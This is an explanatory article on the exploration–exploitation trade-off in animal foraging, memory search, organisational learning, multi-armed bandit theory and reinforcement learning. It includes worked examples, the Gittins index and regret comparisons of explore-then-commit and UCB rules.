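# Exploring first, then exploiting: a search strategy in foraging, cognition, bandit algorithms and reinforcement learning

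## What exploring and exploiting mean in four settings

A searcher explores when it chooses an option partly for what it will learn or find there, giving up some immediate reward. It exploits when it chooses what currently looks best, or keeps using a source it has already found. Ecologists, psychologists, statisticians, management researchers and computer scientists all use these terms, and all describe searchers that search widely at first and later concentrate on the best thing they have found.

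A great tit choosing between two feeders is about the simplest case. One feeder gives up food more often, but the two look alike, so the bird has to try both, and it gets a little less food by visiting the poorer one. A person naming as many animals as possible may think of lion, zebra and giraffe at once. When the African animals run short, the person can search for one more or switch to Australian animals. Hills, Todd and colleagues use this example of memory search in *Exploration versus exploitation in space, mind, and society*. On the web, an algorithm may choose which of two versions of a shop's page each visitor sees, before anyone knows which version draws more clicks. A program that learns a video game only from the score starts by pressing buttons more or less at random, then favors whatever has earned points so far, which may keep it from ever finding the moves that earn many more.

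In the web page example, the two pages are the options, or "arms", a name taken from the levers of slot machines. This is a bandit problem, in which a searcher chooses repeatedly among options and can learn their average payoffs only by trying them. The reward is what the searcher collects, which is a click here and a seed, a newly remembered animal or a point in a game in other settings. A policy is the rule for making the next choice, given the situation and what the searcher has seen so far. The horizon is the number of choices left, such as ten thousand visitors to a website or three more dinners before a traveller leaves the city. The environment is stationary if each option's chance of reward stays the same over time, so that last week's visitors are a fair guide to next week's.

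Regret is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Suppose page A gets a click from 5% of visitors and page B from 10%. Showing B every time gets about 100 clicks per thousand visitors. Alternating between the pages gets about 75, so the regret is about 25 clicks.

The statistician Herbert Robbins worked with the same quantity before it had its present name. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, imagined two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for every head. One simple policy is to stay with a coin after a head and switch after a tail. If the coins land heads with probabilities a and b, this policy earns in the long run

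(a + b − 2ab) / (2 − a − b)

dollars per toss. Robbins showed that it falls short of the better coin by at most 17.2 cents a toss, whereas picking one coin blindly and sticking with it can cost an average of 50 cents. The guarantee is less comforting for web pages. With click rates of 5% and 10% the formula gives 75.7 clicks per thousand visitors, hardly better than alternating, because most visitors click on nothing and the policy keeps switching.

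Robbins also found a policy whose average loss per toss shrinks to zero. It reserves some tosses for each coin in advance, spaced so that they never run out but make up an ever smaller share of the total. These tosses are for exploring, and all the others go to the coin with the better average so far.

### How the words change meaning

In a bandit problem, exploring means accepting a lower expected reward in return for information. If page B is ahead of page A after a hundred visitors, showing A to the next visitor will probably do slightly worse than showing B. The only reason to show A is that it may have done worse so far by chance.

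The terms are used differently in patch foraging. A patch is a cluster of resources, in space or in memory, that yields less as the forager uses it, such as a berry bush or the category of African animals. Ecologists commonly call staying in a patch exploitation and travelling to the next one exploration, whether or not the animal learns anything on the way. Under the marginal value theorem, the classic model, a forager should leave a patch when its current rate of gain falls to the average for the environment. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, sets out the model's assumptions: the forager is "completely informed", recognises each type of patch on meeting it, and makes no use of anything it could find out while feeding. This forager learns nothing and moves on only because food in its current patch is running low, so by the bandit definition it never explores.

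Real animals are seldom so well informed, and Stephens gives a second economic reason for leaving a patch. An animal may learn from its time there that the patch was poor from the start. By contrast, a bird that leaves a good bush because it has eaten the berries can leave without having learned anything. An observer who records only the departure cannot tell which reason applied, and Stephens noted that biologists knew little about how much each reason matters in nature.

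In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program (the "agent") learns from rewards, textbooks usually define exploration and exploitation by estimated value. Mehlhorn, Newell and colleagues (2015) illustrate this in *Unpacking the Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoff* with the epsilon-greedy rule. The agent mostly exploits by picking the option with the best record, but with a small probability, epsilon, it explores by picking another at random. This definition ignores how much the agent learns from a choice. A random press of a button it has already tried ten thousand times counts as exploration, although it teaches the agent almost nothing, and a first try of an unfamiliar button with the highest estimate counts as exploitation, although it may teach a great deal. Other researchers avoid this oddity by defining exploration as choosing the more uncertain option,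 which can reverse how the same button press is classified.

In a game, each move changes the situation in which the agent makes its next move, whereas one visitor's click on a web page does not change the next visitor's choice. To explore a game, an agent may have to make many unpromising moves in a row before it reaches a part it has never seen.

### Three task structures

Distinguishing tasks by what the searcher gives up to explore, and by what happens afterwards, clears up much of the confusion. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2019), in *Search as a simple take-the-best heuristic*, separate tasks in which every choice brings a reward, so that rewards accumulate during the search, from tasks in which the searcher explores first and a single final choice determines the reward, as when a hungry tourist inspects several restaurants and then eats in one. Tasks of the first kind also differ in whether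 the good option lasts or is depleted with use.

| Task structure | What exploring costs | What ends it | Does it return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way sequence | Reward lost on options that look or prove worse | Enough knowledge, or too few choices left to make use of more | Not unless the environment changes |
| Repeated cycle | Time and energy spent travelling or searching without gain | Finding the next patch | Yes, whenever a patch runs down |
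| Sampling before choice | No reward, only time and effort | A decision to stop looking, or a limit on looking | No, the final choice closes the task |

The great tit with two steady feeders and the shop with two web pages face a one-way sequence, while the person naming animals goes through a repeated cycle. But the field that studies a task does not determine the task's structure. Foraging tasks, for example, can be one-way sequences. Hills and colleagues point out that where patches do not run down, a forager should stay for good once it has found one of the best type, and that trap-building spiders do take up permanent sites after a period of sampling. The shop's task would become sampling before choice if it showed both pages to a panel of testers before launch and published the winner.

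The game-learning agent can fit either case. If its developers care only about how well the finished program plays, points lost in training don't matter in themselves, and training looks much like sampling before choice. Yahosseini and Moussaïd list reinforcement learning among their examples of search that separates the two phases. If the same agent has to learn while doing a job in which every mistake has serious consequences, it faces a one-way sequence, and its losses while learning count.

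Sampling before choice fits the usual definition of exploration only loosely, since the searcher gives up no reward by looking. Looking still takes time, which may be limited. In one part of their experiment, Yahosseini and Moussaïd had 50 people move along a row of 63 fields for 30 rounds. Participants saw the payoffs only of the field they stood on and its immediate neighbours, and their pay depended on where they stood in the last round. They lost nothing at the time by walking past a good field, but they needed enough rounds to walk back to it. With T rounds left, they could go at most half of T fields, rounded down, and still return. A shopper comparing cars online can go back to the first one at any time.

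### Where the ideas came from

William Thompson studied an early form of the bandit problem in 1933, when he asked how to divide patients between two treatments while evidence about them was still coming in. He proposed giving each treatment to a share of patients equal to the current probability that it was the better one. Robbins took up the general question in a lecture in Auburn, Alabama, in November 1951, which became the 1952 paper. Statisticians had mostly fixed the size and make-up of their samples before an experiment began, and Robbins wanted designs that could change as the results arrived. He singled out one precedent, the small surveys that P. C. Mahalanobis ran in Bengal in 1938 to plan a large survey of the land planted with jute. Thompson does not appear among the eleven items in Robbins's bibliography. A 2024 memoir of Robbins from the National Academy of Sciences counts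 multi-armed bandits among the research areas he created, which fairly reflects his influence but gives Thompson a little too little credit.

Robbins saw in the two coins a simplified version of "how we learn—or should learn—from past experience". Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, published in 1976, started from the question of how long to stay with a food source that is running down, which involves no learning. *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models* (Dunning, 1990) quotes Charnov's standard for leaving as the "average capture rate for the habitat", and lists among the theorem's assumptions that the environment repeats itself. The theory therefore included a repeated cycle from the beginning, unlike Robbins's coin problem, which was set up as a one-way sequence.

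James March made the two words a fixed pair in management research. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) credited earlier work by Joseph Schumpeter, John Holland and Timur Kuran, and used both words broadly. Exploration included search, risk taking, play and innovation, while exploitation included refinement, efficiency and execution. He worried that organisations get quick, clear feedback from what they already do and slow, uncertain feedback from anything new, so learning from experience steadily crowds out exploration. He thought the result could be "effective in the short run but self-destructive in the long run".

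March uses "exploration" even more loosely in his best-known simulation. Fifty individuals hold beliefs about 30 features of the world, and the organisation holds an official set of beliefs, its "code". Individuals gradually adopt the code, and the organisation gradually updates the code to match the beliefs of individuals who are right more often than the code is. The organisation ends up knowing more when individuals adopt the code slowly, because it can learn only from people who still disagree with the code. March calls this exploration, although it consists of remaining disagreement, and nobody in the model decides to explore or gives up a reward to find something out.

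### One problem or several

The cognitive scientist Peter Todd co-wrote two 2015 reviews that draw different lessons from all this. In one, Hills and colleagues argue that search problems in different fields share similar structures and, often, similar solutions. They trace the trade-off through animal foraging, visual search, memory, problem solving and group behaviour, and match up each field's terms for it: intensive and extensive search in foraging, local and global search in memory, focused and diffuse search in vision. They also include depth-first and breadth-first search from artificial intelligence, but this pair fits less well, because those are orders in which a program visits the branches of a tree, and the program earns no reward along the way in either case.

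The word "often" is an important qualifier in Hills and colleagues' claim, because two problems with the same structure can have different best solutions if mistakes do more harm in one of them or there is less time to solve it. They also make a stronger proposal, that search in space and search in the mind share neural mechanisms with a common evolutionary origin. A match between equations cannot establish this proposal, because it is about brains.

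Mehlhorn and colleagues object that researchers use the terms inconsistently, and they call the idea of a single trade-off "a stark oversimplification". They find that some definitions depend on what the searcher does (switching or staying), some on the value and uncertainty of the option it picks, and some on what it gets from the choice (information or reward). A few laboratory tasks can separate information from reward. In "observe or bet" experiments, people on each trial either watch which of two lights comes on and earn nothing, or bet on a light and earn money without seeing the result. Outside the laboratory, a hummingbird that drinks from a flower gets nectar and learns about the flower at the same time.

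The same behaviour can also count as exploration under one definition and exploitation under another. In a common experiment on risky choice, people draw outcomes from two options for as long as they like, with no money at stake, and then make one choice that counts. Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig call everything before that choice pure exploration, because it yields only information. Cleotilde Gonzalez and Varun Dutt see a gradual move towards exploitation during the sampling, because people switch between the options less as they go on. Mehlhorn and colleagues trace the difference to the definitions, one based on outcomes and the other on behaviour, so more data from the same experiment would not settle this part of the disagreement.

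Whether an animal is exploring or exploiting also depends on scale. A hummingbird that feeds in one meadow all afternoon is exploiting it if the patch is the meadow, but exploring every few seconds if the patch is a single flower. Mehlhorn and colleagues therefore treat exploration and exploitation as ends of a continuum, and they think the same behaviour can fall at different points on it depending on the scale. Exploration also doesn't always come first and then stop. A starving bird may eat whatever it meets without sampling first, and chipmunks keep inspecting other feeding sites after they have settled on one.

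Their objection applies most directly to the direction of the switch. A searcher deciding when to stop sampling needs some idea of how much further sampling would improve its choice, while one deciding when to stop feeding and leave needs some idea of what it could gain elsewhere, allowing for the effort of getting there. A rule that works well for one decision may not help with the other.

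## Why early exploration can pay: information and remaining time

What a searcher learns is useful only if it could change a later choice. If a traveller will eat at a particular restaurant tomorrow no matter what, trying a new one tonight can't improve tomorrow's dinner.

In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) use a puzzle called Pandora's box to show where the gain from exploring comes from. A searcher pays to open boxes and finally keeps one prize. She already has a prize of 10, and a closed box, which costs 1 to open, contains either 14 or nothing with equal probability. After the fee, the box alone is worth 6 on average, less than the prize she has. But opening it raises her expected total to 11, because she keeps the 10 if the box is empty. If the box could never contain more than 10, opening it would only waste the fee.

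In a bandit problem, the searcher can use a good discovery at every later choice, so a discovery is worth more when more choices remain. Berry, Chen and colleagues (1997) write in *Bandit Problems With Infinitely Many Arms* that it generally makes sense to pass over an option with a high average and test others when many choices are left, and that the high average becomes more attractive as the end approaches. If one option is certain to be better than the rest, testing is pointless however many choices remain.

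### A worked example

Suppose one option pays 1 with probability 0.6, and the searcher knows this. The other also pays 1 or 0, but the searcher has never tried it and considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). After s successes and f failures, the chance that it pays next time is

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

The estimated probability of success is 1/2 before any trial, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure. The first trial therefore lowers expected immediate reward by 0.1.

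Backward induction shows whether the trial is worth it by starting from the last choice and working backwards. On the last choice, the searcher simply takes the option with the higher chance of a reward.

Take three choices, with the unknown option first. If it succeeds, the searcher stays with it. A second success raises its chance to 3/4, and a failure lowers it to 1/2, in which case she uses the known option for the last choice. The two remaining choices are then worth

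2/3 + (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 0.6) = 1.367.

If the first trial fails, the known option is better for both remaining choices, which are worth 1.2. The whole plan yields

1/2 + (1/2 × 1.367) + (1/2 × 1.2) = 1.783.

Choosing the known option three times yields 1.8, so the trial is not quite worth it.

With four choices, a first success leaves three. If a second success follows, the last two choices are worth 3/4 + (3/4 × 4/5) + (1/4 × 0.6) = 1.5. If a failure follows instead, the unknown option is back to 1/2, and the searcher does best to take the known one twice, for 1.2. The three choices after a first success are therefore worth

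2/3 + (2/3 × 1.5) + (1/3 × 1.2) = 2.067.

After a first failure she takes the known option three times, for 1.8. The total is

1/2 + (1/2 × 2.067) + (1/2 × 1.8) = 2.433,

against 2.4 for the known option throughout. One extra choice has reversed the answer.

| Choices left | Known option throughout | Unknown option first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | −0.100 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.133 | −0.067 |
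| 3 | 1.800 | 1.783 | −0.017 |
| 4 | 2.400 | 2.433 | +0.033 |
| 5 | 3.000 | 3.087 | +0.087 |

In every row, the trial gives up 0.1 in expected reward, but a first success is worth more when the searcher has more chances to use it. The trial should therefore come early, since delaying it gives up the same amount and leaves one fewer choice to benefit. With four choices, taking the known option first and the unknown one second yields 0.6 + 1.783 = 2.383, less than either plan above. Psychologists use an experiment called the Horizon Task to test whether people are sensitive to the number of remaining choices.

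Suppose the second option has already succeeded nine times and failed nine times. Its chance of success is still 1/2, but one more success would raise it only to 11/21, or 0.524. It would need six successes in a row to overtake the known option. With only four choices left, no result could make it the better option, so trying it again would only lower the expected reward.

Hudja and Woods (2025), in *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, simulated a million problems with two unknown options, uniform priors and 25 choices. The best policy took the option with the lower expected reward on about 5% of choices 2 to 10 and about 2% of choices 11 to 25. When two options have equal averages, it chooses the one with fewer trials, except on the last choice, when new information can no longer be used. Most of the information gained under the best policy comes from options that already look at least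 as good as the alternative.

A searcher with more choices left has reason to explore more in total, but to spend a smaller share of those choices exploring. Berry and colleagues studied a searcher with an endless supply of untested options, whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one good strategy for n choices, the searcher drops each option at its first failure. If an option succeeds √n times in a row, the searcher stays with it. If √n options fail before that happens, the searcher settles on the best one so far. This means testing at most 10 options for 100 choices, and at most 100 for 10,000. The expected share of failures is at most 2/√n. For 10,000 choices that is 2%, and no strategy can get it below about 1.4%.

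### Why one known option gives a one-way sequence

In the worked example, once the searcher chooses the known option, she never goes back to the unknown one, however many choices she has in total. Choosing the known option doesn't change her beliefs about the unknown one, and it leaves her one fewer choice in which to use a discovery. An unknown option that was not worth trying before is therefore even less worth trying afterwards.

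Bradt, Johnson and Karlin (1956), in *On Sequential Designs for Maximizing the Sum of n Observations*, worked this out for a fixed number of equally important choices. Richard Bellman treated the case where later rewards count for steadily less. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, extended the result to all "regular" weightings, in which the current choice's share of the remaining weight never falls over time.

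A medical trial comparing a new treatment with a standard one has this form if doctors already know the standard treatment's success rate. *The Application of Two-Armed Bandit Strategies to Clinical Trials* (Berry, 1976) describes the best plan in two stages: doctors first gather information on the new treatment, then give everyone else the standard one. The first stage may be skipped or last for the whole trial. If enough patients remain, continuing with the new treatment can be right even after a long run of failures.

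The switch is final even when it is a mistake. In the example with four choices, an option that succeeds 90% of the time will fail its first trial one time in ten, and under the best policy the searcher then never tries it again. The policy is best on average across the success rates the unknown option might have, but the searcher can still lose a good option through bad luck. The argument also requires both success rates to stay fixed, since a change could give the searcher a new reason to explore.

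### The Gittins index

With two unknown options, the searcher learns about whichever one she chooses, so the argument for a single switch fails. Statisticians long regarded this problem as hopeless. In *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, Weber repeats Peter Whittle's story about a well-known researcher who was asked what he would say if someone had solved it. The researcher replied that it "is not of such a nature that it can be solved". John Gittins and David Jones had solved an important version in a paper they presented in 1972 and published in 1974.

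In their version the choices go on indefinitely, and a reward t choices from now counts βᵗ times as much as one today, where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Equivalently, each choice has a probability 1 − β of being the last, so β = 0.9 means ten choices on average. The Gittins index of an option is

G = sup over τ ≥ 1 of E[Σ βᵗrₜ] / E[Σ βᵗ], with both sums running from t = 0 to τ − 1.

Here rₜ is the reward from the option's trial number t, E is the expected value, and τ is the time at which the searcher stops using the option. She may base τ only on the results so far, and "sup" means the highest value over all such stopping rules. The top of the fraction is discounted reward and the bottom is discounted time, so the index is the best average rate of reward she can get from the option when she may stop if the results are poor. It is also the guaranteed reward per choice that would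 leave her indifferent between starting with the option and taking the guaranteed reward. Always choosing the option with the highest index is the best policy.

Weber gives a table of indices for options that give a reward of 1 or 0, with uniform priors and β = 0.9. An untested option has an index of 0.703 and a 0.5 chance of success. Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indexes*, call the difference the learning component, which here is 0.203. It shrinks as evidence accumulates. The index is 0.635 after one success and one failure, and 0.545 after seven of each, while the chance of success remains 0.5. A little-tested option can therefore rank above one with a better record. An option with one success and two failures has a 0.400 chance of success and an index of 0.5163. An option with five successes and six failures has a higher chance of success, 0.462,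 but a slightly lower index, 0.5156.

The table also shows why the best policy may go back and forth. Take two untested drugs, A and B, and start with A:

- A succeeds, and its index rises to 0.800. The doctor uses it again and it fails, which lowers the index to 0.635.
- B, still untested, is at 0.703, so the doctor tries B. It fails and drops to 0.500.
- A is ahead again at 0.635. It fails twice more, falling to 0.516 and then to 0.434, and the doctor returns to B.

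While the doctor was using A, A's index changed but B's did not. A known option's index never changes, so once the unknown option's index falls below it, the doctor never goes back to the unknown option.

Surprisingly, an option's index does not depend on the other options. In Weber's proof that the index policy is optimal, the searcher pays a fee each time she uses an option, set so that she can just break even. Whenever she would rather quit, the fee drops just enough to keep her playing. She can never expect a profit, so her expected rewards are at most the fees she expects to pay. Each option's fees can only fall over time, say 10, 10, 9, 5 for one and 20, 15, 7, 4 for the other. Because discounting gives early payments more weight, she pays the largest discounted total by always choosing the option with the highest current fee, in the order 20, 15, 10, 10, 9 and so on. The index policy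 follows this order and breaks even, so its expected discounted rewards equal that total, which no policy can exceed.

Scully and Terenin call the theorem "rather fragile". It requires independent options that do not change when not chosen, and it fails if the number of choices is fixed. For example, suppose option A is equally likely to give a reward every time or never, while option B has a 5 in 7 chance of giving a reward half the time and a 2 in 7 chance of giving one every time. With two choices, the expected total reward is 1.321 when starting with A and 1.286 when starting with B. If there is also a third option with a known reward probability of 0.67, starting with B becomes best, at 1.346, compared with 1.340 for the third option and 1.335 for A. No index that rates each option separately can produce this reversal, so Hudja and Woods used backward induction for their fixed horizons.

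When options are independent and give a reward of 1 or 0, the best policy is to stay with an option after a success. In *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit*, Berry proved this for a fixed number of choices. The rule can fail when the options are related. Bradt and his colleagues found a case in which the only best policy switches after a success and stays after a failure.

### When exploring first does not pay

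The relevant horizon is the number of choices the searcher can still make after seeing a result. Berry considers a trial in which doctors learn no patient's outcome until they have treated the last patient. All the patients should then get the treatment that looks better at the start, however many there are.

Heavy discounting has the same effect as a short horizon. In the worked example, even complete knowledge of the unknown option would raise the expected reward of each later choice only from 0.6 to 0.68. If each choice counts half as much as the one before, all later choices together count as much as the present one. Complete knowledge would then add 0.08 to the expected reward, less than the 0.1 lost by trying the unknown option. In a related result, Fristedt and Berry (1988), in *Optimality of myopic stopping times for geometric discounting*, prove that below a certain discount factor,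 a searcher should give up an unknown option as soon as its next reward looks unfavourable. More patience usually means more exploration, but Quah and Strulovici (2013), in *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*, describe exceptions in which a more patient person stops earlier. These can arise with complications such as time-inconsistent preferences.

A searcher has no reason to explore if she gets the same information whichever option she chooses. If she could watch the unknown option's results without choosing it, she would start with the known option, switch only if the other pulled ahead, and expect 2.533 from four choices. In a less obvious case from Berry, doctors know that one of two treatments works for 75% of patients and the other for 25%, but not which is which. A success with one treatment is as informative as a failure with the other, so the doctors learn the same amount from each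 patient whichever treatment they give. The best plan is always to give the treatment that currently looks better, which cures 74 of 100 patients on average. A plan by Marvin Zelen first switches treatments after each failure, then settles on the one that did better. It cures 72.6 with a first stage of 14 patients and 70.9 with one of 33.

The worked example also assumes that the searcher can return to the known option after a failure. If the first failure ends the search, as it might for an animal close to starving, four choices yield an average of 1.306 successes with the known option and 1.283 with the unknown one. The unknown option then has the higher average only when there are at least five choices. Danger can also favour the unknown option. An animal that needs four successes in a row to survive has a 13% chance with the known option and a 20% chance with the unknown one, because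 the unknown one might turn out to be very good. Berry and Fristedt, in *Two-armed bandits with a goal*, analyse this kind of problem, in which the searcher must reach a target before falling to a lower limit.

Exploring can sacrifice less reward later, and then it may be better to wait. Suppose the searcher has three choices and the second earns nothing, whichever option is taken. Taking the known option first, testing the unknown one second and then choosing the better one yields 1.233, while starting with the unknown option yields at most 1.15. The weights in this case are not regular, and the best policy moves from the known option to the unknown one, which it never does in the standard problem.

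A shop that sets one price for a whole day loses more from a bad price when it has more customers. *Regulating Greed Over Time in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) models this by multiplying the day's reward by the number of customers, and its algorithms use that number when deciding how much to explore. Wu, Guo and Liu (2017), in *Adaptive Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff for Opportunistic Bandits*, apply the idea to computer networks, where a poor configuration matters less when traffic is light. They prove that if exploring loses no reward whenever the load is below some threshold, their algorithm's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. *Opportunistic Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the approach to reinforcement learning, where existing algorithms relied on the implicit assumption that the loss from exploring stays the same over time.

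## When a bandit algorithm should stop exploring

Working backwards from the last choice, as in the worked example, gives the best policy, but it requires prior beliefs about every option and a lot of computation when there are thousands of choices. Companies usually follow a simpler rule, showing visitors two versions of a web page equally often for a while, then using the one that did better for the rest of the month. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, proved that in the long run this kind of rule loses at least twice as much as necessary.

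An explore-then-commit rule has three parts. The sampling rule chooses which option to try during exploration, usually each in turn. The stopping rule ends exploration, either after a preset number of trials or once the results look clear enough. The decision rule picks the option to keep, normally the one with the highest average reward.

### The cost of testing and the cost of a wrong choice

Suppose the rewards of each arm vary around a fixed mean in a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation of 1, and the two means differ by a gap Δ. There are T choices in total, and the algorithm first tries each arm n times. It is then sure to use the poorer arm n times, and if it picks wrongly, it uses that arm for the remaining T − 2n choices as well. The expected regret is

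R = Δ × [n + (T − 2n) × P(wrong)], where P(wrong) = Φ(−Δ√(n/2)).

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With 10,000 choices and a gap of 0.2, the two losses add up as follows.

| Trials of each arm | Cost of testing | Chance of a wrong choice | Expected cost of a wrong choice | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 15.9% | 314 | 324 |
| 100 | 20 | 7.9% | 154 | 174 |
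| 283 | 57 | 0.9% | 16 | 73 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.08% | 1 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 200 | under 0.001% | 0 | 200 |

With 50 trials of each arm, the algorithm picks the wrong one about one time in six and then loses 0.2 on each of the 9,900 remaining choices. With 1,000 trials of each, it almost never picks wrongly, but it loses 200 during the test itself. The best length is 283 trials of each arm, according to a formula that Garivier and his colleagues derive.

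The chance of choosing the wrong arm after n trials of each falls roughly as e^(−nΔ²/4), and a wrong choice can reduce the total reward by up to ΔT. To keep the expected loss from a wrong choice from growing with T, the algorithm has to bring the chance of error down to about 1/T. For long horizons, this takes about 4 log(T)/Δ² trials of each arm, where log is the natural logarithm. Each trial of the poorer arm reduces the expected reward by Δ, so the regret is about 4 log(T)/Δ.

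A shop that doesn't know the gap can't use either formula. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, considers testing for a set fraction of the horizon, and notes that if T is very small compared with 1/Δ², there isn't enough time to identify the better arm. A rough calculation gives the best length for a fixed test. After τ trials, the estimates are off by about 1/√τ, so the algorithm may settle on an arm that is worse by about that much and keep it for nearly all T choices. The total regret, about τ + T/√τ, is lowest when τ is about T^(2/3), and is then also of order T^(2/3). For a million choices, that is about 10,000, leaving out constants, whereas the best rules keep the regret near √T, or 1,000, even for the least favourable gap.

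*Stochastic Linear Bandits with Partially Observed Actions* (2026) gets the same T^(2/3) regret rate in a harder problem, where the algorithm sees only some features of each option and must estimate how the missing features relate to the observed ones. Because a single estimation phase can't improve on that rate, the paper's main algorithm works in repeated epochs.

In some problems, small errors lose little reward, so one fixed test is enough. In *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (2025), the options are the points of a stretched sphere, and the reward is highest at one point and falls off smoothly around it. The reward changes little near that point, so an error of 1/√τ in the estimate after τ exploratory choices loses only about 1/τ per later choice. Total regret over T choices is then about τ + T/τ, which is lowest when τ is about √T. The paper's algorithm first estimates how strongly rewards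 depend on the option, uses this estimate to set the length of a second round of exploration, and then chooses the same point every time. Its worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the best possible when T is large.

### How much commitment costs

When the gap is known, the algorithm can explore much less if the results determine when the test ends. Abraham Wald showed in 1945 that a test which may stop at any time needs, on average, about a quarter as many observations as a fixed-size test with the same small chance of error. It can stop early when the data are clear, while a fixed test must always be long enough to allow for unlucky runs. Garivier and his colleagues apply Wald's test by trying the arms in turn until one arm's total reward is ahead by log(TΔ²)/Δ. In the example, that is a lead of 30. The better arm's lead grows by an average of 0.2 per pair of trials, so the test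 takes about 150 pairs and loses about 30 in reward. The chance of choosing the wrong arm is at most 1 in 400, which adds at most 5 to the expected loss.

The algorithm can halve the leading term again by never committing to an arm. Δ-UCB, a rule for when the gap Δ is known, normally chooses the arm it has used more often. It returns to the other arm whenever the highest plausible value for that arm's mean is nearly Δ above the more-used arm's average.

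When the gap is unknown, the explore-then-commit algorithm stops exploring once the arms' averages differ by more than √(4 log(T/(2n))/n) after n trials of each arm, where T is the total number of choices. For 10,000 choices, the required difference is 0.40 after 100 trials of each arm and 0.14 after 500. An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule never commits, and instead always chooses the arm with the highest plausible mean.

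Garivier and his colleagues proved that each type of rule has regret of about C log(T)/Δ when T is large, and that no rule of the same type can have a smaller C. They also ran 400,000 simulations with a gap Δ of 0.2 and horizons T of up to 50,000, and estimated C from the slope of the regret.

| Rule | Gap known? | C in theory | C log(T)/Δ for T = 10,000, Δ = 0.2 | C in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
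| Test of fixed size, then commit | Yes | 4 | 184 | 3.65 |
| Test with flexible end, then commit | Yes | 1 | 46 | 1.03 |
| Never commit (Δ-UCB) | Yes | 1/2 | 23 | 0.77 |
| Test with flexible end, then commit | No | 4 | 184 | 2.98 |
| Never commit (UCB) | No | 2 | 92 | 1.59 |

The figures of 184, 92, 46 and 23 are only leading terms and can be far from the actual regret. In this example, the best fixed test has an expected regret of 73 rather than 184, because with only 10,000 choices it is better to accept a 0.9% chance of error than to try each arm 921 times. As T increases, the difference between a fixed test's regret and its leading term grows without limit, although their ratio approaches 1.

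In the simulations, committing multiplied the slope by 1.9 when the gap was unknown, close to the theoretical factor of two, but by only 1.3 when the gap was known. At short horizons, the explore-then-commit rule for an unknown gap did very well. The other rules overtook it only once TΔ² was much larger than 10, or well over 250 choices for a gap of 0.2. A shop with a few hundred visitors therefore has little reason to avoid a simple test.

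*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) finds the same problem with leading terms in published data such as movie ratings. At every horizon tested, algorithms that are optimal in the long run had less regret than the theoretical lower bound, which holds only as T goes to infinity.

### Where the factor of two comes from

Before an algorithm can safely give up an arm, it needs enough evidence to rule out that it is the better one. An algorithm that never commits uses the better arm nearly all the time, so its estimate of that arm's mean soon becomes almost exact, and only the poorer arm's mean is still uncertain. An algorithm that tests both arms equally and then commits has to compare two uncertain averages, and the difference between them has twice the variance of a single average.

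The proof makes this exact with the pair of means that is hardest to tell from the true pair but reverses the order of the arms. In a Gaussian problem, each trial of an arm provides x²/2 units of evidence against a mean x away from the true one, and the algorithm needs about log(T) units in total.

- If the algorithm never commits, the closest alternative raises the poorer arm's mean by just over Δ. Each trial of that arm provides Δ²/2 units, so the algorithm needs 2 log(T)/Δ² trials, at a cost of Δ each.
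- If it tests equally and commits, the closest alternative moves both means to just past the midpoint between them, a shift of only Δ/2 each. A pair of trials provides Δ²/4 units, so the algorithm needs 4 log(T)/Δ² pairs. Each pair includes one trial of the poorer arm and again costs Δ.

If the algorithm knows the gap Δ between the two arms' means, it can rule out these close alternatives. The only other possibility is that the arms have swapped places, which it can detect from log(T)/Δ² pairs of trials by sampling both arms equally. If it also knows one arm's mean, the other arm's mean must be either Δ below or Δ above that value. These two possible means are 2Δ apart, so log(T)/(2Δ²) trials are enough.

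The penalty may be smaller with more arms. Garivier and his colleagues considered an explore-then-commit rule that divides its trials among the arms in the optimal proportions for finding the best arm. If the other K − 1 arms are equally poor, the rule's long-run regret is at most 1 + 1/√(K − 1) times the minimum, a factor of 2 for two arms and 1.33 for ten. They conjecture that the factor stays close to 2 when two arms are much better than the rest.

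### Rules that mix exploring and exploiting

Most standard bandit algorithms keep exploring, but less and less, instead of having a separate test phase. In the formulas below, mᵢ is the average reward of arm i so far, and Nᵢ is the number of times the algorithm has tried that arm.

**Decreasing epsilon-greedy** makes random choices among all the arms less and less often, with probability εₜ at choice t. A schedule that Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer analysed in 2002 is

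εₜ = min(1, cK/(d²t)),

where K is the number of arms, d is a lower bound on the gap and c is a constant. With two arms, d = 0.2 and c = 5, every choice is random up to the 250th, and after that the probability is 250/t. The decrease matters over long horizons. If epsilon stays at 10%, half of the random choices go to the poorer arm, which costs at least 10,000 over a million choices with a gap of 0.2. Random choices under the decreasing schedule cost about 230.

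**Softmax** chooses arm i with probability

pᵢ = exp(mᵢ/θ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ/θ).

The algorithm chooses almost evenly among the arms when the temperature θ is high, and nearly always takes the arm with the best average when θ is low. At any fixed temperature it keeps choosing worse arms indefinitely, so the temperature has to fall over time for exploration to fade.

**Upper confidence bound** rules choose the arm with the highest value of

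mᵢ + √(2 log(T/Nᵢ)/Nᵢ).

Garivier and his colleagues analyse this version. The added term is an uncertainty bonus, which shrinks as the algorithm tries the arm more often. The Gittins index also favours little-tested arms, but this bonus is much easier to compute and requires no prior beliefs.

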